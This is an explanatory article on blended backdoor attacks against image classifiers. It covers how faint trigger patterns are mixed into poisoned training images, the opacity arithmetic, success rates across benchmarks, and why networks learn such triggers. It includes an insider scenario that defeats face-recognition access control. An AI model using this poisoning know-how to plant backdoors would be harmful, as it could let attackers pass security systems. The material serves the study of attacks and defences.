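# Blended backdoor attacks on image classifiers: faint trigger patterns, their success rates and how well they escape inspection

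## Backdoors planted through training images

A backdoor attack trains an image classifier to label ordinary pictures correctly but to give the attacker's chosen label to any picture that carries a particular pattern, also chosen by the attacker. In a *blended* backdoor attack, the pattern is a complete picture or a field of random noise, which the attacker mixes into other images at low opacity, like a watermark. The attacker plants the backdoor by slipping some of these mixed images, with false labels, into the classifier's training data.

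Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* and tested it on face recognition. It is now a standard test case, usually called "Blend" or "Blended". A widely used survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), *Backdoor Learning*, classifies it as an invisible attack. How visible the trigger is depends on the pattern and its opacity. At the same opacity, Chen and colleagues could clearly see a Hello Kitty cartoon in their poisoned photographs but could hardly see random noise.

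### How a second rule gets into a classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class it knows, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. Between input and output lie the weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. Nobody sets them by hand. Training starts from a collection of pictures with labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to those labels:

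$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training picture, $z_i$ its label, $F_\Theta$ the network with weights $\Theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the label. The formula does not depend on whether the labels are correct. If fifty pictures of trucks, cats and ships all have the same small mark and are labeled "bird", the sum gets smaller when the network treats the mark as evidence for "bird".

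A backdoor need not make a network worse at classifying ordinary images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that brought backdoors to deep learning, illustrates this with two networks side by side, one that classifies images and one that only looks for the mark, and a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the architecture, so a single set of weights has to do both jobs. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the backdoored network's average error on unmarked digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network with no backdoor. Some of the filters in its first layer (small detectors for local patterns) appeared to respond specifically to the mark. In a larger network for traffic signs, they found no such filters, but they did find groups of neurons in a late layer that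 became active only when the mark was present.

The usual test of a new classifier doesn't reveal a backdoor, because it uses images held back from training and none of them carries the trigger. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared three network architectures and several kinds of trigger in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, and concluded that poisoned models are hard to detect from performance alone.

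### Terms and measures

The *trigger*, which Chen and colleagues call the key, is the fixed pattern that sets off the hidden rule. The *target label* is the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to images with the trigger. A *poisoned image* is a training image that carries the trigger, and a *triggered image* is an image with the trigger that someone shows to the finished model. The distinction matters for blended attacks because the two kinds of image may carry the trigger at different strengths.

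The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training set that is poisoned. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) writes it as $\rho = |\mathcal{I}_p|/N$, the number of poisoned images divided by the total number of training images. Truong and colleagues instead use "poison-rate" for the share within the target class alone, so a rate of 10% for daisies in their flower dataset is 1.8% of the whole training set. The two measures differ much more when there are many classes. In one case, Chen and colleagues injected 115 poisoned faces into a collection of about 600,000, a poisoning rate of roughly 0.02%. All 115 were labeled as the same person. The collection covers 1,283 people, with about 470 pictures each on average, so for a person with an average number of pictures, the poisoned faces would make up about a fifth of the training images under that name.

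Two numbers describe how well an attack works. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger, and the attacker wants it to stay where it was. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it over images that do not belong to the target class already:

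$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

where $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added and $y$ its true class. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 pictures, 100 in each of ten classes, and the target label is "bird". The tester sets the 100 birds aside, adds the trigger to the other 900 and runs them through the model. If it answers "bird" for 855 of them, the ASR is 855/900, or 95%. The birds stay out because a model with no backdoor at all would call most of them birds, and counting them would credit a failed attack with a success rate near 10%. Chen and colleagues add a condition of their own: an answer counts only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, as a face recognition system guarding a door might require. Their success rates are therefore a little stricter than a plain count.

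In *dirty-label* poisoning the attacker puts the target label on images of other things, and in *clean-label* poisoning every poisoned image keeps its correct label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) distinguishes the two by whether the attacker or the honest trainer labels the poisoned images. The original blended attack is dirty-label. Turner and colleagues found that the simple attack mostly fails when the labels are kept correct. They added an opaque trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class, and even at 25% poisoning just one class passed an ASR of 50%. A network can learn to recognise a correctly labelled bird by its beak and feathers without relying on the trigger. A truck labelled "bird" has no such features, so the trigger becomes the useful clue. Successful clean-label attacks first distort the images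 to make them harder to recognise.

### The datasets

Most of the measurements on blended attacks come from six collections of labelled images.

Chen and colleagues used YouTube Aligned Face, a set of face images taken from video frames. After they removed people with fewer than 100 images, it held about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. CIFAR-10, by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100, by the same three researchers, comes from the same source of tiny images but has 100 classes. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains more than 50,000 images of road signs in 43 classes. Tiny ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels, in 200 classes. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with higher resolution than Tiny ImageNet.

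Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, trained the same network, a ResNet18, on four of these with and without a blended backdoor. Their clean accuracies, in percent, show both how unequal the tasks are and how little a backdoor costs:

| Dataset | No backdoor | Blended, 0.3% poisoned | Blended, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
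| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 72.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.2 |
| Imagenette | 87.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 |

No loss in clean accuracy exceeds one percentage point. On Imagenette the backdoored models scored almost a point higher than the clean one, so differences of this size are probably ordinary variation between training runs. Losses can be larger, however. When Chen and colleagues injected 1,154 very faint Hello Kitty images into the face data, clean accuracy fell from 97.83% to 95.59%, a drop that a careful operator might notice.

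### The visible predecessor

BadNets, which predates the blended attack by a few months, uses a *patch trigger*, a small opaque mark that replaces the pixels beneath it. In the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues brightened a single pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner. They first checked that this corner was dark in every original image, to avoid triggering the backdoor by accident. For traffic signs, they used a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, about the size of a Post-it note, and trained the network to classify marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

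Later experiments mostly use a plainer version. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for instance, stamps a 3×3-pixel white square into the bottom right corner and relabels the image as class 0. On a CIFAR image, such a square covers only nine of the 1,024 pixels, but anyone who looks at the corner will see it. Turner and colleagues describe the similar black-and-white original as clearly visible and unnatural.

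The distinction between BadNets and Blended attacks is not always sharp. Chen and colleagues spread their Blended trigger over the whole image, but *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses "Blended" to mean the same 3×3 patch as in BadNets, mixed into the image with a weight of 0.2 instead of stamped on it. A success rate or a claim of invisibility for one version of Blended does not carry over to the other.

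### What the attacker can and cannot do

Gu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker. Training a large network is expensive, so a user hires a cloud service to do it or downloads a finished model, and the attacker is whoever supplies that service or model. This attacker can poison the data, change the learning rate, or skip training and write the weights directly. In some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to alter the training settings to get the network to learn the poisoned data properly. DFBA, one of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues compare, goes further by poisoning no training images and planting the backdoor in a single channel of each layer.

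Chen and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who does not know the network's architecture, its weights or any of the training data except the images the attacker adds. The attacker can add only a small number of images, and the model must still work normally. Earlier work mostly assumed that poisoned images could make up a large share of the training set, such as 20%, which Chen and colleagues consider impractical for deep learning systems that typically need tens of thousands of training images. To simulate the attacker's ignorance of the training data, they split their face data into separate sets for training, making poisoned images and testing.

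Their example is a company that replaces its employee badges with face recognition. Someone on the team that collects and labels the photographs adds a few dozen altered ones under the name of an employee with access to most rooms. From then on, anyone who can present the trigger to the system can pass as that employee. The attacker needs no knowledge of the training data, but still has to get the poisoned images into the collection with the chosen label attached. An insider can do this, and so can someone who publishes a dataset for others to use, which is the scenario Truong and colleagues study.

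Li and colleagues point out that attackers with more access can also use attacks that only alter the training data. An attacker who can alter only the data, however, cannot use attacks that require control over training. WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, intervenes during training in its original form. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which studies defences against poisoned datasets, could include WaNet only by applying the distortion once, before training.

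Some experiments that reuse the attack exceed its original limits on poisoning. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* draws its poisoning rates at random between 5% and 50%, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tests 5%, 10% and 20%. Even a 5% rate means 2,500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10's training set. Success at such rates is evidence that a network can learn the trigger, but little evidence of whether an insider who can add only fifty images would succeed.

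### Why hide the trigger

An attacker who trains the model can use a trigger as visible as a yellow square, because nobody else needs to see the poisoned images. If the attacker only supplies training data, however, the victim has the poisoned images and can look through them. Chen and colleagues' first reason for using a trigger that people do not notice is that it makes a poisoned image less likely to be found and thrown out.

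Their second reason is that a backdoor works like a password. Anyone who recognises the trigger in a training image can copy it and use the backdoor too, and the attacker would rather be the only one who can. The comparison holds up fairly well in their tests, where other patterns of the same kind never set off the backdoor. Keeping the backdoor private therefore depends on how hard the trigger is to see.

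Both reasons apply mainly to the poisoned images. Once the model is in use, there may be nobody checking its inputs, in which case the attacker can use a stronger trigger.

Li and colleagues note that blended images still look mislabelled, since the attack is dirty-label, so an inspector can catch them without seeing the trigger. Turner and colleagues tried a crude version of this check on BadNets-style poisoning. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000, including 100 poisoned images, by how badly the labels fitted. The worst 300 or so included about 20 poisoned images, with labels that were plainly wrong. Mislabelled faces are probably harder to spot than a truck labelled "bird", because few inspectors would know that a stranger's photograph carries another stranger's name.

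## Mixing a faint pattern into an image

Chen and colleagues make a poisoned image by taking a weighted average of two pictures, an ordinary photograph and the trigger:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $k$ the trigger pattern and $x'$ the mixture. The blend ratio $\alpha$ is the pattern's share of the mixture, from 0 (only the photograph) to 1 (only the pattern). A colour image stores a red, green and blue value for each pixel, each from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). The formula combines each value with the corresponding value in the pattern. The photograph and pattern therefore need the same width and height, so an attacker usually has to resize a picture from the internet before using it as the pattern. A detailed drawing loses most of its detail at the 32×32 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image.

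### The arithmetic of one pixel

Suppose a pixel has the value 120 in the photograph and 220 in the pattern. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the mixture is 0.1 × 220 + 0.9 × 120 = 22 + 108 = 130, so the pixel gets 10 levels brighter. If another pixel has the value 240 in the photograph and 20 in the pattern, the mixture is 2 + 216 = 218, so that pixel gets 22 levels darker. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the same two pixels become 122 and 235.6, changes of only 2 and 4.4 levels.

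Subtracting the original value from the mixture gives the change directly:

$$x' - x = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x - x = \alpha\,(k - x)$$

The change depends on the photograph as well as the pattern. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a pattern value of 220 brightens a pixel of 120 by ten levels, darkens a pixel of 240 by two, and leaves a pixel of 220 unchanged. Since $k$ and $x$ both lie between 0 and 255, no pixel can change by more than $255\alpha$ levels, which is about 5 at an opacity of 0.02, 25 at 0.1 and 51 at 0.2. The change reaches this maximum only where the pattern is white and the photograph black, or the reverse. The mixture always lies between the two original values, so it never leaves the valid range.

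*RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, writes the attack more simply as $x + \delta$, as if the attacker added the same quantity to every image. This notation fits a blend only if $\delta = \alpha(k - x)$, which is different for each photograph. At the same blend ratio $\alpha$, a photograph that resembles the pattern $k$ gets a smaller $\delta$ than one that does not. This variation matters because the detection method's guarantee depends mainly on the size of $\delta$.

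What does stay the same across poisoned images is the layer $\alpha k$. Every one of them consists of this layer plus a dimmed copy of the photograph, $(1-\alpha)x$. The dimming lowers the photograph's own contrast. For two pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$, with pattern values $k_1$ and $k_2$, the difference after blending is

$$x'_1 - x'_2 = (1-\alpha)(x_1 - x_2) + \alpha\,(k_1 - k_2)$$

If the pattern has the same value at both pixels, only the first term is left, so two pixels that were 40 levels apart are 36 apart at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 apart at $\alpha = 0.5$. If the pattern values differ, the second term adds a step that was not in the photograph.

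The formula has no rounding step, but ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so 235.6 becomes 236. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this hardly matters. At 0.02, the lowest training opacity in Chen and colleagues' results, rounding to the nearest level removes the change wherever the pattern and photograph differ by less than 25 levels, because the change there is less than half a level. For a mid-grey pixel of 128, a random pattern value is that close about 19% of the time. Changes that survive rounding range from one to five levels. Below $\alpha = 1/510$, or roughly 0.002, even white over black changes a pixel by less than half a level, so the rounded file is identical to the original.

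Some software drops the decimals instead of rounding. A pixel that should brighten from 120 to 120.9 then stays at 120, while one that should darken to 119.9 falls to 119, so the whole image ends up slightly too dark. An experiment that keeps the mixed values in memory as decimals has neither problem. At very low opacities, an attacker who has to deliver image files may therefore not get the same success rate as in such an experiment.

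### A cartoon and a field of noise

Any image can serve as the pattern. Chen and colleagues tried two: a picture of the cartoon cat Hello Kitty, and random noise in which every pixel value from 0 to 255 is equally likely. The attacker generates the noise once and blends it into all the poisoned images and later into the triggered ones, since fresh noise each time would give the network no consistent pattern to learn.

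The contrast formula explains why the cartoon and the noise affect a photograph differently. Inside an evenly coloured part of the cartoon, neighbouring pattern values are equal, so the photograph only loses a little contrast and takes on a tint. At the cartoon's outlines, the pattern values jump, which adds edges to the photograph that together form the shape of a cat. Noise adds a jump between almost every pair of neighbouring pixels, but these jumps don't form a shape. They appear as speckle with a standard deviation of about $74\alpha$ levels, or 15 levels at an opacity of 0.2. The noise also pulls the photograph slightly towards mid-grey.

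Chen and colleagues poisoned their training data with a Hello Kitty image at opacities of 0.02 and 0.05, and with noise at 0.1 and 0.2. Noise needs a higher opacity than Hello Kitty for the attack to work well, but it is also harder to notice at the same opacity.

### Glasses as a trigger

Chen and colleagues acknowledge a practical drawback of blending a pattern into the whole image. The attacker has to change every pixel, and do so again each time they use the backdoor. Someone in front of a door camera cannot lay a faint cartoon over the entire picture unless they can tamper with the image after the camera has taken it.

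Their second construction therefore uses an opaque accessory that a person could wear. They found pictures of black-framed reading glasses and purple sunglasses on the internet and pasted them onto the faces in several sizes. The glasses replace the pixels they cover and leave the rest unchanged, so this is a patch trigger.

The third construction, which they call Blended Accessory Injection, makes the glasses translucent:

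$$x'_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \alpha\,k_{i,j} + (1-\alpha)\,x_{i,j} & \text{outside } R(k) \\ x_{i,j} & \text{inside } R(k) \end{cases}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give a pixel's position, and $R(k)$ is the set of positions where the accessory picture is transparent, which is everywhere outside the glasses. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a skin pixel with value 120 under a dark lens with value 60 becomes $0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 120 = 108$. A pixel on the chin keeps its value because it is outside the glasses.

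The other two constructions are special cases of this one. If $R(k)$ is empty, no pixel is transparent and the formula becomes the whole-image blend. If $\alpha = 1$, the first line reduces to $k_{i,j}$ and the result is the opaque accessory. The general formula has two independent settings, the area the trigger covers and its opacity, and later versions of the attack vary both.

The attacker can blend a faint image of a pair of glasses into the training images, at an opacity of 0.2 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and then wear a real pair to trigger the backdoor. The glasses do not have to be specially made, and anyone who knows which pair to wear can use them.

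When Chen and colleagues tried this with a camera, they found that the attack needed both digitally blended faces and real photographs of people wearing the glasses to work well. They photographed five friends from five angles, in a pair of sunglasses and in a pair of reading glasses, which gave 50 pictures. To test one person, they added the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses to the training data, together with up to 180 digitally blended faces. The trigger is fully opaque in the real photographs, so the camera version loses some of the concealment that blending was meant to provide, although faces with glasses are common in face datasets.

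### Different opacities for training and use

The blend ratio can differ between training and testing. Chen and colleagues write $\alpha_{\text{train}}$ for the poisoned images and $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ for the triggered ones, and usually make $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ larger. A low $\alpha_{\text{train}}$ helps the poisoned images pass inspection. The triggered image only has to produce the target label once, and in their experiments the success rate rises with $\alpha_{\text{test}}$.

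Since the change to each pixel is $\alpha(k - x)$, raising the opacity from 0.02 in training to 0.2 at test time makes every change ten times as large without changing its direction. For the pixel of 120 under a pattern value of 220, the change grows from 2 levels to 20. The photograph also loses contrast, by a fifth at 0.2 and by half at 0.5. This matters little to the attacker, who does not want the model to recognise what is in the photograph.

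Chen and colleagues increase the opacity most for the glasses, from 0.2 in training to 1 in use. A later variant, Adaptive Blend by Qi and colleagues, has a much smaller gap. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), a paper on defending against poisoned datasets, its opacity is 0.15 in training and 0.2 in testing. The variant also cuts the pattern into 16 pieces and leaves about half of them out of each poisoned image. In the general formula, the missing pieces belong to $R(k)$, which now differs for every image.

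A poisoned image contains half the trigger's pieces at three quarters of the opacity, so its total pixel change should be 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 of the change in a triggered image. Tajalli and colleagues measured total changes of 87 and 232 on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 0.375, and the ratio is nearly the same on the other three datasets. Measuring only the triggered images would therefore make the poisoned data seem almost three times as heavily altered as it is.

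### Other attacks with faint triggers

Surveys often list the blended attack beside others that change images subtly without averaging them with a fixed picture. SIG adds a sinusoidal signal, a regular wave of lighter and darker stripes, to images of the target class and keeps their correct labels. Refool imitates the reflections seen in photographs taken through glass, and it uses several different reflections for the same target label. WaNet warps the image slightly, like a picture on stretched rubber, so it needs no second picture. BppAttack uses colour quantization, which reduces the number of distinct colour values in the image by shifting each pixel to one of the values that remain.

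### What later papers call "Blended"

Most later experiments do not use Chen and colleagues' own settings. Many take the attack from a public code collection, and the collections differ.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *BackdoorBench* that they built the best-known benchmark, also called BackdoorBench, because the field lacked a common standard. Researchers used such different settings, and had such trouble reproducing each other's methods, that comparisons were often unfair or unreliable. Their Blended attack uses Hello Kitty as the trigger with a single opacity of 0.2, according to the list of settings in the 2022 *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*. The code also accepts any other picture as the trigger and has separate parameters for the training and test opacities, according to BackdoorBench's documentation page *attack.Blended*.

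The usual benchmark version trains on the Hello Kitty pattern at an opacity of 0.2, four to ten times the original training opacity. Chen and colleagues poisoned their images at 0.02 and 0.05, and used 0.2, at which they could clearly see the cat, for testing. Hello Kitty is also the more conspicuous of their two patterns. An experiment with this default therefore shows that a network can learn a fairly obvious watermark, but not that it would learn one an inspector could miss.

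Wu and colleagues used the values recommended in each method's original paper where there were any, and otherwise looked for values that gave results close to the published ones. They then kept each attack's settings fixed across 8,000 combinations of attack and defence. For a few methods, they also tested how much the settings matter, varying the patch size for BadNets and the wave frequency for SIG. They did not vary Blended's opacity, so their results cover it at only one strength.

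The second collection is BackdoorBox, a Python toolbox that Li, Ya and colleagues (2023) built so that researchers could run attacks and defences in one framework. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* follows the toolbox's default CIFAR configurations for its "Blended" trigger, a faint white patch in the corner of the image. In the general formula, $R(k)$ is then everything except nine pixels, so this trigger is a blended accessory. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) uses Blend as the standard example of a *global* trigger, one that covers the whole image, and BadNets as the example of a *local* one. By that definition, the patch is a local trigger, like BadNets.

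At the same opacity, whole-image noise can change an image more than fifty times as much in total as the small white patch, although the patch changes each pixel it covers by more on average. In a CIFAR image where every value is 120, the patch at opacity 0.2 raises nine pixels by 27 levels each, a total of 243 levels per colour channel. The noise at the same opacity changes each of the 1,024 pixels by about 13 levels on average, a total of roughly 13,000 per channel. The patch also has no effect if the corner of a photograph is already pure white, because $k - x$ is zero there and the "triggered" image carries no trigger.

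Tajalli and colleagues used BackdoorBench's Blend attack in their October 2026 measurement study, probably at its default opacity of 0.2. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the formula limits the change in any pixel to $\alpha$, and the largest changes they report for Blend are between 0.191 and 0.2 on the four datasets. The same reasoning gives an opacity of about 0.15 for the poisoned images of Adaptive Blend, which matches the published setting and supports this inference.

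The table sets these versions side by side.

| Source | Pattern | Area | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Hello Kitty | whole image | 0.02 or 0.05 in training, 0.1 or 0.2 in testing |
| Chen and colleagues | random noise | whole image | 0.1 or 0.2 in training, 0.1 to 0.5 in testing |
| Wu and colleagues | Hello Kitty | whole image | 0.2 |
| Tajalli and colleagues | BackdoorBench version | whole image | 0.2 (inferred) |
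| *RPP* | Hello Kitty | whole image | 0.2 |
| *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* | Hello Kitty on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, noise on Tiny ImageNet | whole image | 0.1 |
| *Two Sides of the Same Coin* | Hello Kitty on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, noise on Tiny ImageNet | whole image | 0.1 |
| *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* | white square | 3×3 pixels in a corner | 0.2 |

Two papers that both report a success rate for "Blended" may therefore have tested triggers that differ in pattern, area and strength. The trigger can also change between datasets within one paper. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* switches from a cartoon on CIFAR-10 to noise on Tiny ImageNet, so a difference between the two results could come from the images or the trigger, and separating these effects would require further runs.

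Results for defences have the same problem. Neural Cleanse, one of the defences in BackdoorBench, searches for a pattern that would push images into a given class, and flags the model if it finds a small one. This search targets triggers like a nine-pixel patch rather than a faint cartoon across the whole picture. A defence that removes "Blended" backdoors in one paper may have been tested only on the easier version.

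The papers also differ in where the poisoned images come from. Chen and colleagues' attacker adds new images to the training set. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, the attacker alters and relabels existing training images, replacing the clean originals. This makes little difference with a few dozen poisoned images. At the 50% poisoning that the paper allows, half of the correctly labelled training images are gone, and their absence, as well as the trigger, may contribute to any loss of clean accuracy.

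## Why a classifier learns a pattern that is hard to see

At an opacity of 0.05, a blended noise pattern changes a typical pixel by about four brightness levels out of 255. A person looking at a photograph of a truck ignores such faint speckle. Training, however, moves a network's weights towards using any combination of pixel values that predicts the labels. The pattern's consistency across poisoned images therefore matters more than its strength in any one pixel.

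### One pattern, one label

Suppose an attacker blends the same noise into pictures of trucks, cats and ships and labels them all "bird". The simplest possible classifier shows how training picks up the noise. It has one weight per pixel value for each class, and its "bird" score is the weighted sum of the pixel values. One training step changes the bird weights in proportion to

$$\Delta w_{\text{bird}} \propto \sum_i \big(\mathbb{1}[z_i = \text{bird}] - p_i\big)\, x_i$$

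where $p_i$ is the probability of "bird" that the classifier currently gives image $i$, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for images labelled "bird" and 0 for the rest. The step adds bird-labelled images to the weights and subtracts the others, with the worst-classified images counting most. If $p_i$ is close to zero for $m$ poisoned images, their share of the sum is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} x'_i = m\alpha k + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i$$

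The pattern $k$ enters $m$ times with the same sign. The photographs differ, so a pixel that is bright in one is often dark in another, and what remains of their differences grows only with about $\sqrt{m}$. Their common part, the average photograph, is of little use for recognising the poisoned images because the correctly labelled images contain it too, and those with other labels push the weights the opposite way. For noise at an opacity of 0.05, 100 poisoned images contribute about 1.4 units of pattern to a typical weight and 2.4 units of leftover photograph. With 1,000 images the figures are 14 and 7.5, and the weights begin to look like the trigger. (These numbers, and those for the detector below, are rough calculations and not published results.)

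Training a deep network changes filters in many layers instead of one weight per pixel, but the updates from the poisoned pictures still add up where the pictures share structure and partly cancel where they differ. The network could also memorise each poisoned picture separately, which would reduce the training loss without making the trigger work on new pictures. But a single rule about the pattern reduces the loss on all the poisoned pictures at once.

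Several results from 2017 fit this account. When Chen and colleagues gave their poisoned models the pattern with no face underneath, the models always assigned it the target label. In another attack, the poisoned images were nearly identical copies of one person's photograph, with each pixel value shifted at random by up to five levels. Five copies among about 600,000 training images were enough for a 100% success rate on new variations of that photograph in all ten repetitions. Blended images share only a faint layer, and the blended attack needed many more of them.

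The size of the shared part also mattered for the translucent glasses. The attack needed about ten times as many poisoned faces with black frames as with purple sunglasses to reach the same success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face, although the two pairs also differ in colour and shape.

### Adding up faint evidence

An idealised detector shows how much information a faint pattern leaves in an image. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let the detector know the pattern $k$ exactly. It computes

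$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(k_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) x_i$$

over all $n$ values in the image, so brightness counts in favour of the trigger where the pattern is bright and against it where the pattern is dark. In a photograph unrelated to the pattern, these contributions roughly cancel. Blending shifts every pixel towards the pattern, so it adds a small amount to the score at nearly every position. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the pattern and $\sigma_x$ that of the photographs, the score rises by about $\alpha n \sigma_k^2$, while its ordinary variation from one photograph to the next is about $\sigma_x \sigma_k \sqrt{n}$. The signal, in standard deviations, is

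$$d = \frac{\alpha n \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_x \sigma_k \sqrt{n}} = \frac{\alpha\, \sigma_k \sqrt{n}}{\sigma_x}$$

Uniform noise has $\sigma_k = 1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.289. At an opacity of 0.05, the typical change to a pixel is 0.05 × 0.289 = 0.014 of the brightness range, against image variation of perhaps 0.25. One pixel value therefore gives a signal of 0.06 standard deviations, which is too weak to reveal the trigger on its own. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, which together give a signal of 3.2 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the two average scores would misclassify about 5% of clean images and 5% of triggered ones. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values and a signal of 22 standard deviations, so the detector would almost never be wrong.

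The calculation assumes that the pattern and the photograph are uncorrelated. This holds on average for randomly drawn noise but may not hold for a cartoon, whose large bright and dark areas can line up with a bright face on a dark background and give a clean photograph a high score. The detector is also given the pattern, whereas a network has to extract it from the poisoned images. The result therefore shows only that the images contain evidence of the pattern, and that a larger image contains more of it at the same opacity. At an opacity of 0.02, the signal is 1.3 in the small image, too weak for this method to detect reliably, but 9 in the large one.

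### Why the cartoon was easier to learn than the noise

Total pixel change alone cannot explain why a noise pattern needed a higher opacity than a Hello Kitty cartoon in a 2017 study by Chen and colleagues. They trained a face recognition network called DeepID from scratch with 115 poisoned faces, then tested each pattern at an opacity of 0.2. The cartoon succeeded on 83% of faces after training at an opacity of 0.02, and the noise on 54% after training at 0.2. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), no pixel differs from mid-grey by more than 0.5, so the cartoon contributed at most 0.01 per pixel during training. The noise contributed 0.058, almost six times that limit.

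The two patterns are hard to compare because they never had the same opacity in training, and the cartoon was ten times stronger in the test than in training while the noise was equally strong in both. Training on a very faint trigger may make a network more sensitive to stronger versions of it, but this probably does not explain the whole gap.

Part of the reason may be that DeepID is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image. A cartoon's outline contains long stretches of similar edge, so a few filters respond to it in many places, and those filters are also useful for faces. Noise looks different at every position, so no small set of filters matches all of it. Processing also weakens noise more than it weakens the cartoon. Averaging each 2×2 block of pixels, as a network or a resizing step might do, halves the strength of the noise but leaves a flat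 area of the cartoon unchanged. If the training procedure shifts images by a pixel or two at random, the shifted copies of the noise no longer line up, while those of the cartoon still mostly overlap. These explanations of the 2017 result are conjecture. A direct test would train both patterns at equal strength and vary only their smoothness.

The order seems to reverse with a pretrained network. For VGG-Face, another face recognition model, Chen and colleagues froze the first 37 layers, which had already been trained on clean faces, and retrained only the last. The noise pattern reached a success rate of 99.86% with 11 poisoned images, while Hello Kitty reached 92.70% with 1,154. The opacities again differ, this time in favour of the noise, which was blended at 0.2 in training and 0.5 in testing, compared with 0.05 and 0.2 for the cartoon.

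If the victim retrains only the last layer, the backdoor has to use features the network already computes. Strong noise looks unlike anything in clean face photographs, so it may push those features in an unusual direction that is nearly the same for every photograph, which a single layer can learn from very few examples. A cartoon at 5% may hardly change the features, and unlike DeepID, the network cannot learn new filters for the faint outline. How easily a network learns a pattern therefore probably depends on which layers the victim trains as well as on the pattern itself.

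### How a trigger's size and direction matter

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, or per feature if an earlier network has processed the image. The attacker picks each training point with probability $\rho$, moves it by a fixed vector $\eta$ and gives it the target label. They count the attack as successful if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered points, is of the same order as a clean model's error on clean points.

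Their main result bounds this error from above. For a loss such as the absolute error, the bound for triggered points is

$$r^{\text{bd}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big[\, r^{\text{poi}} + C \max_{i} h_i\big(\|\eta\|/4\big)\Big]$$

Here $r^{\text{poi}}$ is the model's ordinary error on data like its poisoned training set, and $C$ is a constant. The function $h_i(r)$ is the share of clean points in class $i$ that lie at least a distance $r$ from their class average along the trigger's direction. The bound holds only if the trigger is at least four times as long as the gap between the two class averages in that direction. With enough data, the first term becomes small for many learning methods. The second term measures how far clean data spreads into the region the trigger moves points to, and more data does not reduce it.

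A longer trigger works better because it leaves less overlap between clean and triggered data. At a given length, a trigger works best in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. For Gaussian data, this is the direction of least variance. The trigger's squared length must in this case grow with the logarithm of the number of training examples, because a clean model improves with more data and so sets a higher standard for the backdoor. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds.

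This last case is the theory's explanation for invisible triggers. Most arrangements of pixel values never occur in photographs, so there are many directions in which natural images show almost no variation. A small step in one of these directions separates triggered images from all clean ones. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of direction using artificial data with two classes in a plane, varying the trigger's length and angle and averaging over 20 runs. Error on triggered points fell as the trigger got longer and was lowest when the trigger was at right angles to the line between the classes. That right-angle direction was also the one in which the data varied least.

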